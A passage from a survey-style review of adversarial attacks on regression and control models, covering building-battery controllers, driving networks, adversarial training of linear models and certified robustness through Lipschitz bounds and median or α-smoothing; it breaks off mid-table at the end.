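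The first network the researchers attacked chose from 20 fixed levels of charging and discharging, so it was in effect a classifier. Without an attack, the building used 0.88 times as much grid electricity as it would have without the network. Two standard attacks on classifiers changed about 99% of the network's choices, which would normally count as almost complete success. But electricity use rose only to 0.91 and 0.93 times that baseline, because most of the new choices were close to the old ones.

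The researchers also trained a second network to find the worst possible action in each situation and forced the first network to take it. Electricity use rose to 3.27, but the perturbations had to be about ten times as large. They changed temperature readings by several degrees, which would have been obvious.

The new method targets the boundary between charging and discharging. For the network with 20 levels, it keeps only the highest score among the charging levels and the highest among the discharging levels, then attacks the result as a classifier with two labels. For a network that outputs a single number y, positive for charging and negative for discharging, it adds a second output, −y. If y is 0.4, the two scores are 0.4 and −0.4, so the label is charging. The attacker lowers y until the label changes to discharging, then continues to lower it.

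The table compares this "bifurcated" attack with a direct one. The attacker could change each input by up to 5% of its range.

| Network's output | Attack | Electricity use | Daily peak | Charging and discharging swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | Direct | 1.02 | 1.11 | 27% |
| Continuous | Bifurcated | 1.24 | 1.93 | 95.7% |
| 20 levels | Direct | 0.89 | 0.92 | 4.2% |
| 20 levels | Bifurcated | 0.96 | 1.14 | 26.1% |

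Aiming for the important boundary made the attack much more harmful. The direct attack on the continuous network tries to move the output as far as possible in either direction, so a battery that was charging may just charge faster. The direct attack may also have been a weak baseline, because the researchers describe it as starting from the unaltered input, where its gradient is zero. It evidently moved from there, perhaps because of rounding errors, but a random start might have made it stronger.

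Attacks harmed the network with 20 levels less than the continuous one, the opposite of what we would expect if thresholds made models more fragile. The two networks in the table also used different training algorithms, so Broda-Milian and colleagues trained a third, continuous network with the same algorithm as the one with 20 levels. A smaller, stealthier attack raised electricity use by 0.104 for this network and by only 0.025 for the one with 20 levels.

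Rounding alone probably doesn't explain the difference. It absorbs shifts too small to reach the next level, but the classifier attacks reached another level 99% of the time. The network with 20 levels may have learned scores that respond less to its inputs. The networks were also trained differently, with the third needing 80 times as many episodes and a different reward. Under the stealthy attack, the network with 20 levels did worse on hour-to-hour swings in the building's demand, which grew by 0.142, compared with 0.123 for the continuous network in the table. A grid operator who has to match those swings might see no advantage in the fixed levels.

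Unlike with the generator, the cost of a wrong decision with the battery doesn't jump at the boundary, because switching from slow charging to slow discharging changes little. The cost grows as the attacker pushes further past the boundary. To cause much harm, the attacker has to reverse the decision and also make the reversal large.

### Steering and speed together

The harm from a wrong output in a car depends on the road and the state of the car's other controls. In *UniAda*, Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2026) attacked three neural networks that compute both steering and acceleration from camera images. Their method searches for one faint pattern that makes the car steer right and accelerate when added to every frame of a video clip. It adjusts the weights of the two goals during the search so that neither dominates.

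The researchers tested two networks, CILRS and CILR, on seven simulated clips, changing each colour value by at most 2 steps out of 255. They tested the third, MotionTransformer, on seven clips of real driving, with changes of up to 5 steps. The table shows the share of frames in which the steering moved right by more than each threshold.

| Network | 3.5° | 14° | 21° | 28° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
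| CILRS | 96.3% | 89.5% | 76.5% | 45.4% |
| CILR | 90.5% | 75.3% | 62.2% | 45.1% |
| MotionTransformer | 33.5% | 12.3% | 8.3% | 5.3% |

The average steering error was 29.2° for CILRS, 25.6° for CILR and 3.5° for MotionTransformer. MotionTransformer's error may be lower partly because it also uses estimates of how objects move between frames, which the attacker couldn't change in this test. In a real car, software would compute those estimates from the same altered images, so they would probably change too.

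The measure of error takes direction into account, which makes it more useful for judging harm. A car leaves the road if its steering is wrong by 10° to the right in every frame, but stays roughly on course if the error alternates between 10° right and 10° left. The measure therefore subtracts errors in the direction the attacker did not intend. By this measure, an earlier attack called DeepManeuver steered MotionTransformer in the direction opposite to the one intended in four of the seven real clips.

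Attacking both controls at once produced larger errors in each than attacking one at a time. For CILRS, the steering error was 29.2° when the attacker targeted both controls and 23.7° when the attacker targeted only steering. The researchers conclude that the two goals complement each other. But an attacker who cares only about steering could use the same pattern and also get 29.2°, so the single-goal search must have missed a better solution, and the true worst case may be higher than 29.2°.

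The speed figures are harder to interpret. The average error for CILRS was 22.3 km/h, but the network outputs an acceleration command between 0 and 1, not a speed. The researchers seem to have multiplied this command by 46, because the speed thresholds in the paper (4.6, 13.8, 23.0 and 32.2 km/h) are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 times 46. If so, an error of 22.3 km/h means that the command was too high by about 0.48. How much faster the car would go depends on how long the error lasts.

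In six of the seven simulated clips, the car is stopping for a pedestrian, a red light or another car. Accelerating then could be fatal, while the same error on an empty road might do no harm. The clips are recordings, so a wrong command never moves the car off course, and the researchers couldn't count crashes. In a moving car, each wrong command would change the next camera image, and the network might then correct the error or make it worse.

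## Does adversarial training work for regression models?

Range checks and detectors try to keep false inputs away from a model. Adversarial training changes the model itself. At each step of training, the developer attacks the current model and then adjusts its parameters θ to reduce its error on the attacked inputs:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over δ in S of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

As before, S is the feasible set and L is the loss. The average is over the training data, and y is the correct output for the original input, which is appropriate when the attacker falsifies data. Anand and Pappas also keep the original targets when they fine-tune their electricity forecaster on attacked inputs.

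Developers approximate the inner maximum for a neural network, usually with projected gradient descent, but a linear model with squared loss has an exact formula for it.

### The worst case for a linear model

Suppose the model predicts w·x, the weighted sum of its inputs, and the attacker can change each input by up to ε. The attack shifts the prediction by w·δ, which can take any value from −ε‖w‖₁ to ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The attacker picks whichever end of this range pushes the prediction further in the direction in which it is already wrong, so

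max over δ of (y − w·(x + δ))² = (|y − w·x| + ε‖w‖₁)²

In the earlier model with 100 weights of 0.1 and a budget of 0.05, ε‖w‖₁ is 0.5. A forecast that misses by 0.2 without an attack therefore misses by 0.7 under the worst attack. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) gives the formula for any norm. With an ℓ2 budget, for example, ‖w‖₂ replaces ‖w‖₁.

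Averaged over the training data, the formula becomes

mean squared error + 2ε‖w‖₁ × mean absolute error + ε²‖w‖₁²

So adversarial training of a linear model is ordinary training plus a penalty on large weights. Statisticians have long used such penalties for other reasons. The lasso, one of the best known, minimises the mean squared error plus λ‖w‖₁ and tends to set many weights to exactly zero. When Ribeiro and colleagues fitted a linear model to data on 442 diabetes patients using adversarial training and then the lasso, the resulting weights were almost indistinguishable.

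Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, had already proved an exact link, but for an attacker with a different budget. Their attacker can spread changes to input i over the whole data set in any way, as long as the list of changes has a straight-line length of at most cᵢ. The best fit against this attacker minimises

length of the list of errors + Σ cᵢ|wᵢ|

Changes to input i can increase the length of the error vector by at most cᵢ|wᵢ|. The attacker can reach this limit for all inputs at once by making the changes to each input proportional to the existing errors. If all the cᵢ are equal, the solution is also a lasso solution for some λ. This attacker could concentrate all its changes on a few days, whereas an attacker in adversarial training has the same limit every day. *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization* (2014) shows that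 a daily limit also gives an exact penalty if the loss is the absolute error.

Adversarial training produces a useless model if the attack budget is too large. Suppose a town's electricity demand is 40 megawatts above average on days that are 2 °C warmer than average, and 40 below on days that are 2 °C cooler. For any budget under 2 °C, adversarial training gives the correct weight of 20 megawatts per degree. Above 2 °C, the attacker can make a warm day look cool, and the weight drops abruptly to zero. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that every linear model has such a threshold. They also found that the best budget for training isn't always the one the model will face later.

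### Matching the training to the attacker's access

The penalty ε‖w‖₁ assumes that the attacker can change every input. If the attacker can change at most k inputs, all from an access set A, the best choice is the k inputs in A with the largest absolute weights. The inner maximum becomes

(|y − w·x| + εT)², where T is the sum of the k largest |wᵢ| with i in A

The penalty excludes inputs outside the access set A, as Xu and colleagues' version does for any input whose cᵢ is zero. For a neural network, the developer can exclude these inputs by keeping their δ at zero during training.

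Training against a stronger attacker than the real one can be worse than no defence. Suppose demand is 500 megawatts, plus 10 on working days or minus 10 on holidays, and plus 10 on hot days or minus 10 on cool ones. All four combinations are equally common. The model's calendar and temperature inputs are each +1 or −1, and the attacker can falsify the temperature input by up to 1.2 but can't change the calendar input. The table shows three ways to train a linear model.

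| Training | Calendar weight | Temperature weight | Typical error, no attack | Typical error, false temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | 10 | 0 MW | 12 MW |
| Against an attacker who can change both inputs | 0 | 0 | 14 MW | 14 MW |
| Against an attacker who can change only the temperature | 10 | 0 | 10 MW | 10 MW |

Training against the imaginary attacker produces a model that always predicts 500. It has the largest error in both columns because it has given up the calendar, which was never at risk. The matched model gives up only the temperature. (With a budget of 0.5, all three methods would give the same model, so the mismatch matters only when the budget is large enough to affect the weights.)

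The two penalties also differ when the attacker can choose which inputs to change. Suppose ten thermometers all give the same correct reading, and the model needs weights that add up to 1. The full penalty ‖w‖₁ is 1 whether the model relies on one thermometer or averages all ten. If the attacker can falsify only one thermometer, T is 1 when the model relies on a single thermometer and 0.1 when it averages all ten. Training against the real attacker therefore spreads the weight across the thermometers, which the full penalty does not encourage.

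A defender who is unsure which attacks to expect can train against several attackers. In *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) replace the single worst case with a probability distribution over attacks. They report that this can also protect a model against kinds of attack not used in training.

### What robustness costs in accuracy

Adversarial training often makes a model less accurate when nobody attacks it. For classifiers, it's unclear how much of this loss is inevitable, and Dohmatob and Scetbon (2023), in *Robust Linear Regression*, describe earlier work on both sides. Tsipras and colleagues constructed a problem in which any highly accurate classifier does very badly under attack. But Yang and colleagues observed that natural images of different classes lie well apart, so a classifier whose output changes slowly enough between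 them could be both accurate and robust.

Adversarial training of a regression model inevitably loses some accuracy on unaltered inputs when error under attack is measured against the true value for the original input. A false reading shifts even a perfect model's prediction, so a model that responds less to its inputs than it should can have a smaller error under attack. Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020) prove in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* that this tradeoff remains even with unlimited data and computing power. In their setting, with independent inputs and an ℓ2 limit on the attacker's changes, the best compromise shrinks all the true weights by the same factor.

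Suppose the noise in the outcome is as strong as the signal, and the attacker can shift a perfect model's output by half the signal's standard deviation. By their formulas, halving every weight raises the squared error by 25% when there is no attack and lowers it by 14% under attack. No linear model can do much better under this attack, so the change is worthwhile only if attacks are common. These figures fit Peng and Yang's result that, for the largest error, a special defence can improve only the constant factor.

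Dohmatob and Scetbon extend the analysis to other norms and to correlated inputs. They also identify a "free lunch" threshold, an increase in ordinary error above which a user gives up no robustness, apart from a constant factor. The name overstates the result, because the threshold is the increase in error of a nearly optimal robust model, and users still have to accept that increase.

If error is measured against the true output for the altered input, a perfect model has no error with or without an attack, so accuracy and robustness don't conflict in principle. They can still conflict when data is limited. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) show that adding altered training examples can increase a linear model's ordinary error even when every added output is correct. They propose robust self-training, in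 which an ordinary model labels extra inputs and a second model trains on them too. For linear regression without noise, they prove that this method improves robustness without reducing accuracy. It also reduced both ordinary error and error under attack for image classifiers on CIFAR-10.

Javanmard and colleagues found that adversarial training improves a linear model's ordinary accuracy when the model has more parameters than data points, because the penalty it adds prevents overfitting, but reduces accuracy when data is plentiful.

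Overfitting also makes models easier to attack. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* trained a neural network to predict the fuel economy of 392 cars.

This 2026 paper reports that as the network fitted its training data more closely, its ordinary error rose slightly at most, but its error under attack rose much more. Robustness peaked considerably earlier in training than ordinary accuracy did, so stopping early is a partial defence that takes little effort.

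### Two wind-power networks

Heinrich and colleagues retrained both of their wind-power models, the convolutional network for Germany and the recurrent network for single wind farms. At every training step, they replaced each example with a version altered by an untargeted gradient attack with the same budget as in their tests. The table shows the typical error as a share of installed capacity.

| Network | Training | No attack | Random noise | Gradient attack |
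|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Ordinary | 5.24% | 5.22% | 46.18% |
| | Adversarial | 6.22% | 6.21% | 7.77% |
| Recurrent | Ordinary | 12.90% | 13.01% | 15.30% |
| | Adversarial | 13.24% | 13.29% | 14.99% |

Adversarial training made the convolutional network much more robust. Its robustness score rose from 0.10 or less to at least 0.46 against every target and set of bounds. The network also resisted attacks with goals that were absent from its training. Against the four target patterns, its scores rose from 0.01 or less to at least 0.69, although some individual attacks still succeeded.

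The recurrent network scored at least 0.78 before adversarial training, which raised its score only to 0.82. Its error under attack fell by 0.31 percentage points, while its ordinary error rose by 0.34. Going by these averages, adversarial training reduces the network's overall error only if attackers alter more than half of all forecasts. For the convolutional network, the threshold is about one in 40.

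The scores slightly overstate how well adversarial training works. An error of 7.77% gives a performance score of about 0.78 relative to the retrained network's starting error of 6.22%, but only 0.62 relative to the original network's 5.24%.

Heinrich and colleagues attribute the difference between the networks to their number of inputs. For each hour it forecasts, the convolutional network takes five weather maps, which contain 42,500 wind speeds in all. The recurrent network takes eight wind speeds, one for each hour of the forecast. It also takes 12 past measurements of the farm's output, but the attacker couldn't change those.

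Another likely reason is that the recurrent network had few wrong responses to correct. In one example, the attacker had to change wind speeds by up to about 10 metres per second to make the network's forecast follow a false pattern, and the altered wind speeds often had the same shape as the false forecast. Heinrich and colleagues take this as a sign that the network was responding correctly to the physics. If so, adversarial training could remove that response only by making the network less accurate.

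After adversarial training, the convolutional network may respond too little to small changes in wind speed. Suppose the attacker raises every wind speed by 0.5 metres per second. At 7 metres per second, the cubic rule used earlier implies that a real rise of this size would add 4 to 5 percentage points to Germany's output. If the network followed such changes correctly, an attacker who always pushed in the direction of the existing error could raise the typical error to roughly 10%, rather than 7.77%. This estimate is crude because the effect is smaller in light winds, but it suggests that either the network has become too insensitive to small changes or the attack failed to find the worst case. Testing the uniform change would be an easy way to find out.

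A defence also needs testing against an attacker who knows about it. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) notes that stronger attacks, adapted to the defence, frequently defeat defences supported only by experiments. Heinrich and colleagues' attacker knew the retrained network's parameters, but the test used the same gradient method, budget and starting point as the training, so a different search might do more damage.

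*Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (2026) describes an earlier study in which adversarial training also made electricity forecasts more robust but less accurate.

### Penalising unstable outputs

Nguyen and Raff's stability regularisation applies 100 random changes to each training example instead of searching for the worst change. It penalises the network when its output moves by more than the allowance taken from the nearest neighbour. The table shows the mean squared error on their six prediction tasks, with and without a gradient attack that could change each input by up to 0.1.

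| Predicted quantity | Undefended, no attack | Undefended, attacked | Defended, no attack | Defended, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 14.7 | 48.9 | 14.8 | 25.0 |
| Murders in a community | 1,840 | 2,010 | 252 | 287 |
| Position of a CT scan slice | 94.1 | 522 | 145 | 321 |
| Malware risk | 0.067 | 0.322 | 0.062 | 0.251 |
| Wear of a ship's compressor | 0.00034 | 0.0173 | 0.00031 | 0.0118 |
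| Wear of a ship's turbine | 0.00014 | 0.0132 | 0.00016 | 0.0127 |

The house-price result is the most convincing, because the error under attack almost halved while the error without an attack barely rose. The sevenfold improvement on the murder task comes mostly from better ordinary accuracy, since the undefended network was already very inaccurate without an attack. On the two ship tasks, an attack still multiplied the defended network's error by about 40 and 80. The improvement on the turbine task is well within the variation between training runs.

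A penalty based on random input changes can reflect only a small part of the output shift an attacker could cause. In the linear model with 100 equal weights, a random change within the budget typically shifts the output by about 0.03, while the worst change shifts it by 0.5.

The attacker in these tests knew the defended network's parameters and training data. The defence changes only the training and produces an ordinary network, so the attacker knew almost everything that mattered. But the attack took only ten gradient steps, and Nguyen and Raff had tuned the defences to reduce the error under that same attack. They compared their method with a gradient penalty and a loss that is less sensitive to outliers, but not with adversarial training.

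### People who falsify their own data

Someone selling a house may lie to a valuation model to get a higher price, but has no reason to lie to get a lower one. Ordinary adversarial training guards against both, and so may give up accuracy to prevent lies that nobody would tell. Benfield, Vuong and Zemkoho (2025), in *Countering adversarial evasion in regression analysis*, build the liar's goal into the training of a linear model:

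minimise over w [ max over X in B(w) of F(w, X) ]

B(w) contains the false data X that bring the model's valuations closest to the liars' targets, within a limit on how different the data may look. F is the average squared error on honest data plus the average squared error on false data, both measured against the true values. The problem is bilevel because the developer chooses the weights and the liars then respond to them. It is "pessimistic" because, when several lies serve the liars equally well, the developer assumes they will choose the one that harms the model most.

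The researchers tested the method on 4,898 wines and 414 houses. They falsified 10% of the test data, aiming for valuations two standard deviations too high. At its best settings, the method had a lower error than ordinary linear regression and an earlier bilevel method. Those settings used one simulated false record in training for the wines and two for the houses. With many more, the error rose to about the level of ordinary regression. One false record can be enough because F gives the two averages equal weight, so a single false wine record counts as much as nearly 4,000 genuine ones. The paper identifies the best settings from the test results, so a user who had to choose them in advance might gain less.

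The limit on lies is also weaker than it looks, because it uses cosine similarity, which compares the proportions between features and ignores their size. Someone who multiplies every feature by 1.4 gets a perfect similarity score and raises a linear model's valuation by 40%.

Benfield and colleagues computed the false test data against an initial set of weights, not the weights from the bilevel training, so the test didn't include attackers who knew the defence. A seller who learned how the new model worked might tell a different lie, which is the response the training is meant to anticipate.

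### Neural operators with corrected answers

*Beyond Uniform Sampling* defends a neural operator that solves Burgers' equation, a simple one-dimensional model of fluid flow. The input is the fluid's initial velocity at 64 points, and the attacker can add one smooth bump that mainly affects about 20 of them. The bump can be up to 0.3 high, roughly 30 to 60% of a typical peak.

The defence combines active learning with a denoiser. In active learning, the researchers repeatedly search for bumps that cause large errors, run the physics solver on the altered inputs and add the results to the training data. At least 30% of each new batch consists of unaltered inputs, and this share rises if ordinary accuracy gets worse. The denoiser is a small network that compresses the 64 input values to 32, rebuilds them and blends the result with the original. Every version of the model was limited to 600 simulations.

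| Training | Error without attack | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.27% | 12.15% |
| With random bumps | 3.97% | 4.53% |
| Denoiser only | 2.59% | 2.64% |
| Active learning only | 1.69% | 1.74% |
| Both | 1.21% | 0.83% |

Both parts seem to help, and ordinary accuracy also improves. Random bumps slightly reduced ordinary accuracy, so choosing the training examples carefully probably matters. But the last row can't show a true worst case on the same inputs, because a bump of zero height is allowed and the largest error under attack therefore can't be smaller than the error without an attack. The two figures may come from different test inputs, or the search may have failed. Each result also comes from a single training run.

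The attacker could query the finished model, including its denoiser, but could choose only the position and height of a fixed-width bump. The developers had trained the model on bumps of the same shape. An attacker who knew this would try other shapes, or use gradients to find patterns that the compression does not remove. The researchers acknowledge that they tested only one family of attacks and made no comparison with standard adversarial training.

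When the input is attacked, they compare the model's output with the solver's answer for the altered input, which is the right reference only if the fluid's initial velocity has really changed. But the paper's reasons for the defence include sensor noise, calibration drift and deliberate manipulation. If someone has falsified the readings, a model trained this way will accurately predict the flow those readings describe rather than the real one.

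## What can be guaranteed about a numerical output?

Tests like those in the previous section cover only the attacks that researchers thought to try, whereas a certificate is a proved limit on what any attack within a stated budget can do. A certificate for a classifier guarantees that the label stays the same within some radius of the input, while one for a regression model has to limit how far the output can move.

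### The Lipschitz bound

The simplest certificate uses the model's Lipschitz constant L, the steepest rate at which its output changes anywhere:

|f(x + δ) − f(x)| ≤ L‖δ‖

If a town's demand forecast never changes by more than 20 megawatts per degree, an attacker who falsifies the temperature by up to 2 °C can shift the forecast by at most 40 megawatts. If real demand changes just as fast, no accurate model can have a much lower limit.

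The Lipschitz bound is often too loose to help. Suppose the forecast changes by 20 megawatts per degree on most days but by 200 near 40 °C, where training data is scarce. The Lipschitz constant L is the largest of these rates, 200, so the bound for a 2-degree change in the input on a mild day is 400 megawatts instead of 40.

For a neural network, L is also hard to compute, so a common shortcut is to multiply the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a change. Suppose one layer triples its first input and leaves the second alone, and the next layer does the reverse. Each can stretch a change threefold, so the shortcut gives 9, but together they stretch every change by exactly 3. With ten layers alternating in this way, the shortcut gives 59,049 and the true figure is 243.

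Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) report in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that Lipschitz methods for classifiers can be ten times faster than randomised smoothing, the main alternative, but work with fewer kinds of network and often certify smaller radii.

### Smoothing a classifier

Randomised smoothing works with a model of any size and needs only its outputs. In the standard version for classifiers, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019, the defender makes many copies of the input, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every value, runs the classifier on each copy, and returns the most common label. The certificate applies to this majority vote, not to the original classifier.

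If the winning label gets a share p_A of the votes and the runner-up gets p_B, no perturbation with an ℓ2 size below R can change the winner, where

R = (σ ÷ 2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.64.

The formula describes the worst classifier that fits the votes. An attack moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. If 90% of the cloud has the winning label, the attacker gains votes fastest when the decision boundary is flat, perpendicular to the direction of the attack, and 1.28σ from the centre of the cloud. Even then, the attacker must move the cloud by 1.28σ before half of it crosses the boundary.

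The defender has to estimate the shares from samples. Voráček (2024) describes the usual practice in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* as 100,000 noisy copies per input, with a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. Even if every copy gets the same label, the certified radius can't exceed about 3.8σ, or 1.5σ with 100 copies. Voráček also shows how to stop sampling as soon as the answer is clear, which can save most of the computation.

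### From averages to medians

For numerical forecasts, the obvious replacement for a vote is the average of the model's outputs on noisy inputs. But a single extreme output can move an average by any amount. If 999 forecasts are 500 megawatts and one is a million megawatts, the average is about 1,500 megawatts. A model might produce extreme outputs in a tiny region that the defender's noise almost never reaches, and an attacker could shift the input so that the noise reaches that region more often. Averaging therefore gives no guarantee without some further condition on the model.

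One such condition is that every output lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u, which the defender can enforce by clipping. Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, give the resulting bound. Against an attack of ℓ2 size ε, the average stays between

l + (u − l) × Φ(z − ε/σ) and l + (u − l) × Φ(z + ε/σ)

where z = Φ⁻¹((average − l) ÷ (u − l)).

The perfect model from the earlier town example predicts 500 megawatts at 30 °C and 20 more for each extra degree. The defender adds noise of 1 °C to the temperature, and the attacker can change it by 0.5 °C. If the defender clips forecasts to between 0 and 1,000 megawatts, the guaranteed range at 30 °C is 309 to 691 megawatts, but the attacker can move the forecast only between 490 and 510. The bound is loose because it also has to hold for a model whose noisy outputs are all either 0 or 1,000.

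Chiang and colleagues avoid this problem by using the median of the noisy outputs, or any other percentile. Under an attack of size ε, the output at percentile p stays between the clean noisy outputs at percentiles

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε/σ)

For the median, p is 0.5 and Φ⁻¹(p) is zero, so with a budget of half the noise level, the attacked median lies between the 30.9th and 69.1st percentiles of the noisy outputs for the clean input. In the town example, the noisy forecasts have a median of 500 and a standard deviation of 20, so these percentiles are 490 and 510, which matches the true range exactly. The bound holds even if the output is unbounded, and it is always exact for a linear model with an ℓ2 budget.

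The proof reuses the classifier result. Whether a forecast is below 510 is a yes-or-no question, so smoothing limits how fast the share of "yes" answers can fall as the attack grows. Without an attack, the share is 69.1%. An attack half the size of the noise level can reduce it to 50% at worst, so the median forecast can't rise above 510.

A guarantee of this kind can also cover a decision based on the output. The operator in the earlier example starts a second generating unit whenever the forecast is above 475.7 megawatts, so if the forecast can't fall below 490 megawatts, the unit is guaranteed to start.

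Sampling widens the range slightly. With 1,000 noisy forecasts, a defender who accepts a 0.1% risk of error would use roughly the 737th smallest as the upper limit instead of the 692nd, which raises the limit from 510 to about 513.

Smoothing can also make the forecast itself less accurate. If demand is 400 + 5(T − 18)² megawatts, the correct forecast at 18 °C is 400. With 2 °C of noise, the median of the noisy forecasts is about 409 and the average is 420.

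Chiang and colleagues developed median smoothing for object detectors, which draw boxes around the objects in a photograph. Their method bounds each of a box's four coordinates separately and looks for the worst box within those bounds. The same approach would work for a map of temperatures, but it can overstate the total damage because a single attack may not be able to push every output to its limit at once.

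*FS-IQA* (2025), which certifies models that score image quality, calls certified defences for regression "fundamentally more difficult" than those for classification. This seems too strong, because median smoothing follows so directly from the formula used for classifiers.

### Fixing a tolerance

Rekavandi, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2024), in *RS-Reg*, start from a tolerance that the user chooses. Let p_A be the share of noisy outputs within the tolerance. For any attack with an ℓ2 size of at most

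R = σ × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(P)]

a noisy output still has at least a probability P of being within the tolerance. The user chooses P as well. In the town example, 86.6% of the noisy forecasts are within 30 megawatts of 500. The certified radius is 0.27 °C for P = 80% and 1.11 °C for P = 50%.

Even with P = 80%, one noisy forecast in five could fall outside the tolerance, so Rekavandi and colleagues also certify the average of many such forecasts. This assumes that outputs are bounded, and the certified radii were only slightly larger than without averaging, even at points that met an extra assumption. Their alternative, a "discounted" certificate, allows the average a wider tolerance than the individual outputs.

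In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized α-Smoothing for Regression Models*, Rekavandi, Farokhi and colleagues (2024) replace the plain average with a trimmed one. They sort the noisy outputs, drop a share α from each end and average the rest. With α = 0 this is the ordinary average, and as α approaches one half it becomes the median. If at most a share α of the outputs fall outside the tolerance, the trimming removes all of them. For example, if each of 50 noisy outputs has a 90% chance of being within the tolerance, the final answer is guaranteed to be within it with a probability of at least 0.5% with no trimming, 94% with α = 0.15 and 99% with α = 0.2.

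The paper tests α-smoothing on a network that estimates a camera's position from a photograph, using three places in Cambridge and tolerances of 1 to 5 metres. At one place, α-smoothing gave almost the same certified errors as the discounted method did with a tolerance three times as wide. Photographs with poor lighting or a blocked view often got no certificate. The paper presents its method as the first smoothing certificate for regression models with unbounded outputs, but median smoothing had already provided one in 2020.

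Rekavandi, Farokhi and colleagues also prove that, for P = 50%, the radius is the same as for a classifier with two labels, "within the tolerance" and "outside it". Fixing a tolerance therefore turns regression into classification, so any certificate for classifiers applies. In 2023, Hammoudeh and Lowd similarly reduced regression to classification for attackers who alter the training data.

The reduction to two labels discards some information because it counts forecasts that are too high and too low as the same kind of failure, even though an attacker who raises the temperature reading makes low forecasts rarer. In the town example, it certifies 1.11 °C for a tolerance of 30 megawatts (1.39 °C with half as much noise), whereas median smoothing certifies 1.5 °C, the true limit. The reduction also gives no limit on the damage beyond the tolerance, so a user who wants to know how far a 2 °C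 attack could move the forecast has to repeat the calculation for many tolerances.

A guarantee can also weaken when the number summarises many small decisions. In *Certifiably Robust Image Watermark*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2024) certify hidden strings of bits that mark images as AI-generated. A detector measures the share of bits that match. The researchers compared two classification methods, one of which certifies each bit separately, with a regression method that applies median smoothing to this share. The regression method did best, which they attribute to its handling of correlations between bits.

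Certifying bits one at a time can give a needlessly weak guarantee, even when their errors are uncorrelated. Suppose a watermark has 30 bits and noise corrupts each one independently 10% of the time. Against an attack of 1.5 times the noise level, a bit must be right at least 93.3% of the time to be certified. The bit-by-bit method therefore certifies none of them, while median smoothing guarantees that at least 24 will match.

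### Using the variance and the slope

Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, return to the plain average but use more information about the noisy outputs. If their variance is C and the tolerance is t, the certified radius is

R = σ × √ln(1 + t²/C)

This requires no limits on the output. They then add the length G of the smoothed model's gradient, which measures how steeply the average changes around the input. The largest possible shift for an attack of size R becomes

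√(C − σ²G²) × √(e^(R²/σ²) − 1 − R²/σ²) + RG

The last part, RG, is the shift that a linear model would show. The rest allows for variance that the slope doesn't explain. A linear model has none, so only RG remains.

The table applies each method to the town example, with 1 °C of noise, a tolerance of 30 megawatts and unlimited samples.

| Method | Certified change in temperature |
|---|---|
| Average, outputs between 0 and 1,000 MW | 0.08 °C |
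| Average, using the variance | 1.09 °C |
| Two labels (within or outside the tolerance) | 1.11 °C |
| Average, using the variance and the slope | 1.5 °C |
| Median | 1.5 °C |
| True limit | 1.5 °C |

Real networks aren't linear, so Zhang and Frank tested their method on two image tasks with 100 images each. In one, a network estimates the rotation of a handwritten digit, and in the other, a person's age from a photograph. The table gives the average certified radius as an ℓ2 distance. Both versions of their method also used the known limits on the output.

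| Task | Tolerance | α-smoothing | Variance only | Variance and slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit rotation | 10° | 0.120 | 0.090 | 0.210 |
| Age | 6 years | 0.817 | 1.651 | 2.152 |

Using the slope clearly helps, but the comparison with α-smoothing isn't quite like for like. All the methods used a probability of 0.9, but for α-smoothing this is the required chance that the output is within the tolerance, while for the new method it is the statistical confidence in the estimates.

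The researchers also chose the noise level that gave the largest average radius. For age prediction, that level was 0.75 on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1, which would hide most of a face. A model that predicted an age of 35 for every photograph would have an unlimited radius, so a large radius is impressive only if the predictions are still accurate. The digit results meet this condition, since 95 of the new method's 100 predictions were within 10° of the correct angle and had a certified radius of at least 0.15, compared with 39 for α-smoothing.

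To test how conservative the certificates were, Zhang and Frank attacked the smoothed digit model with projected gradient descent. On average, the attack had to move the input 3.4 times the certified radius to push the output past the tolerance. This average excludes 18 digits for which the attack failed even at the largest distance tried, so the typical gap is probably wider. On two other digits, the attack succeeded inside the certified radius, which a valid certificate rules out. The researchers attribute this to sampling error and acknowledge that their confidence limits are only approximate for a finite number of samples.

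### Smoothing without a certificate

Smoothing can also serve as a practical defence without a proof. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) applies it to models that predict a nearby car's future path from its recent one. The attacker is the driver of that car, who drives slightly differently to cause a wrong prediction. The defence averages 20 predictions, each based on a noisy version of the recent path. The noise is added either to the car's positions or to control inputs such as its acceleration, and the second method keeps the noisy paths physically realistic.

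The researchers tested two models, Trajectron++ and ADAPT, on left turns in a driving simulator and on real German roundabouts. The table shows the average error in metres when the attacker could change the path by up to 1 metre. The smoothed versions use the lowest level of control noise and no retraining.

| Model and data | Original, no attack | Original, attacked | Smoothed, no attack | Smoothed, attacked |
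|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, left turns | 0.47 | 2.06 | 0.64 | 2.56 |
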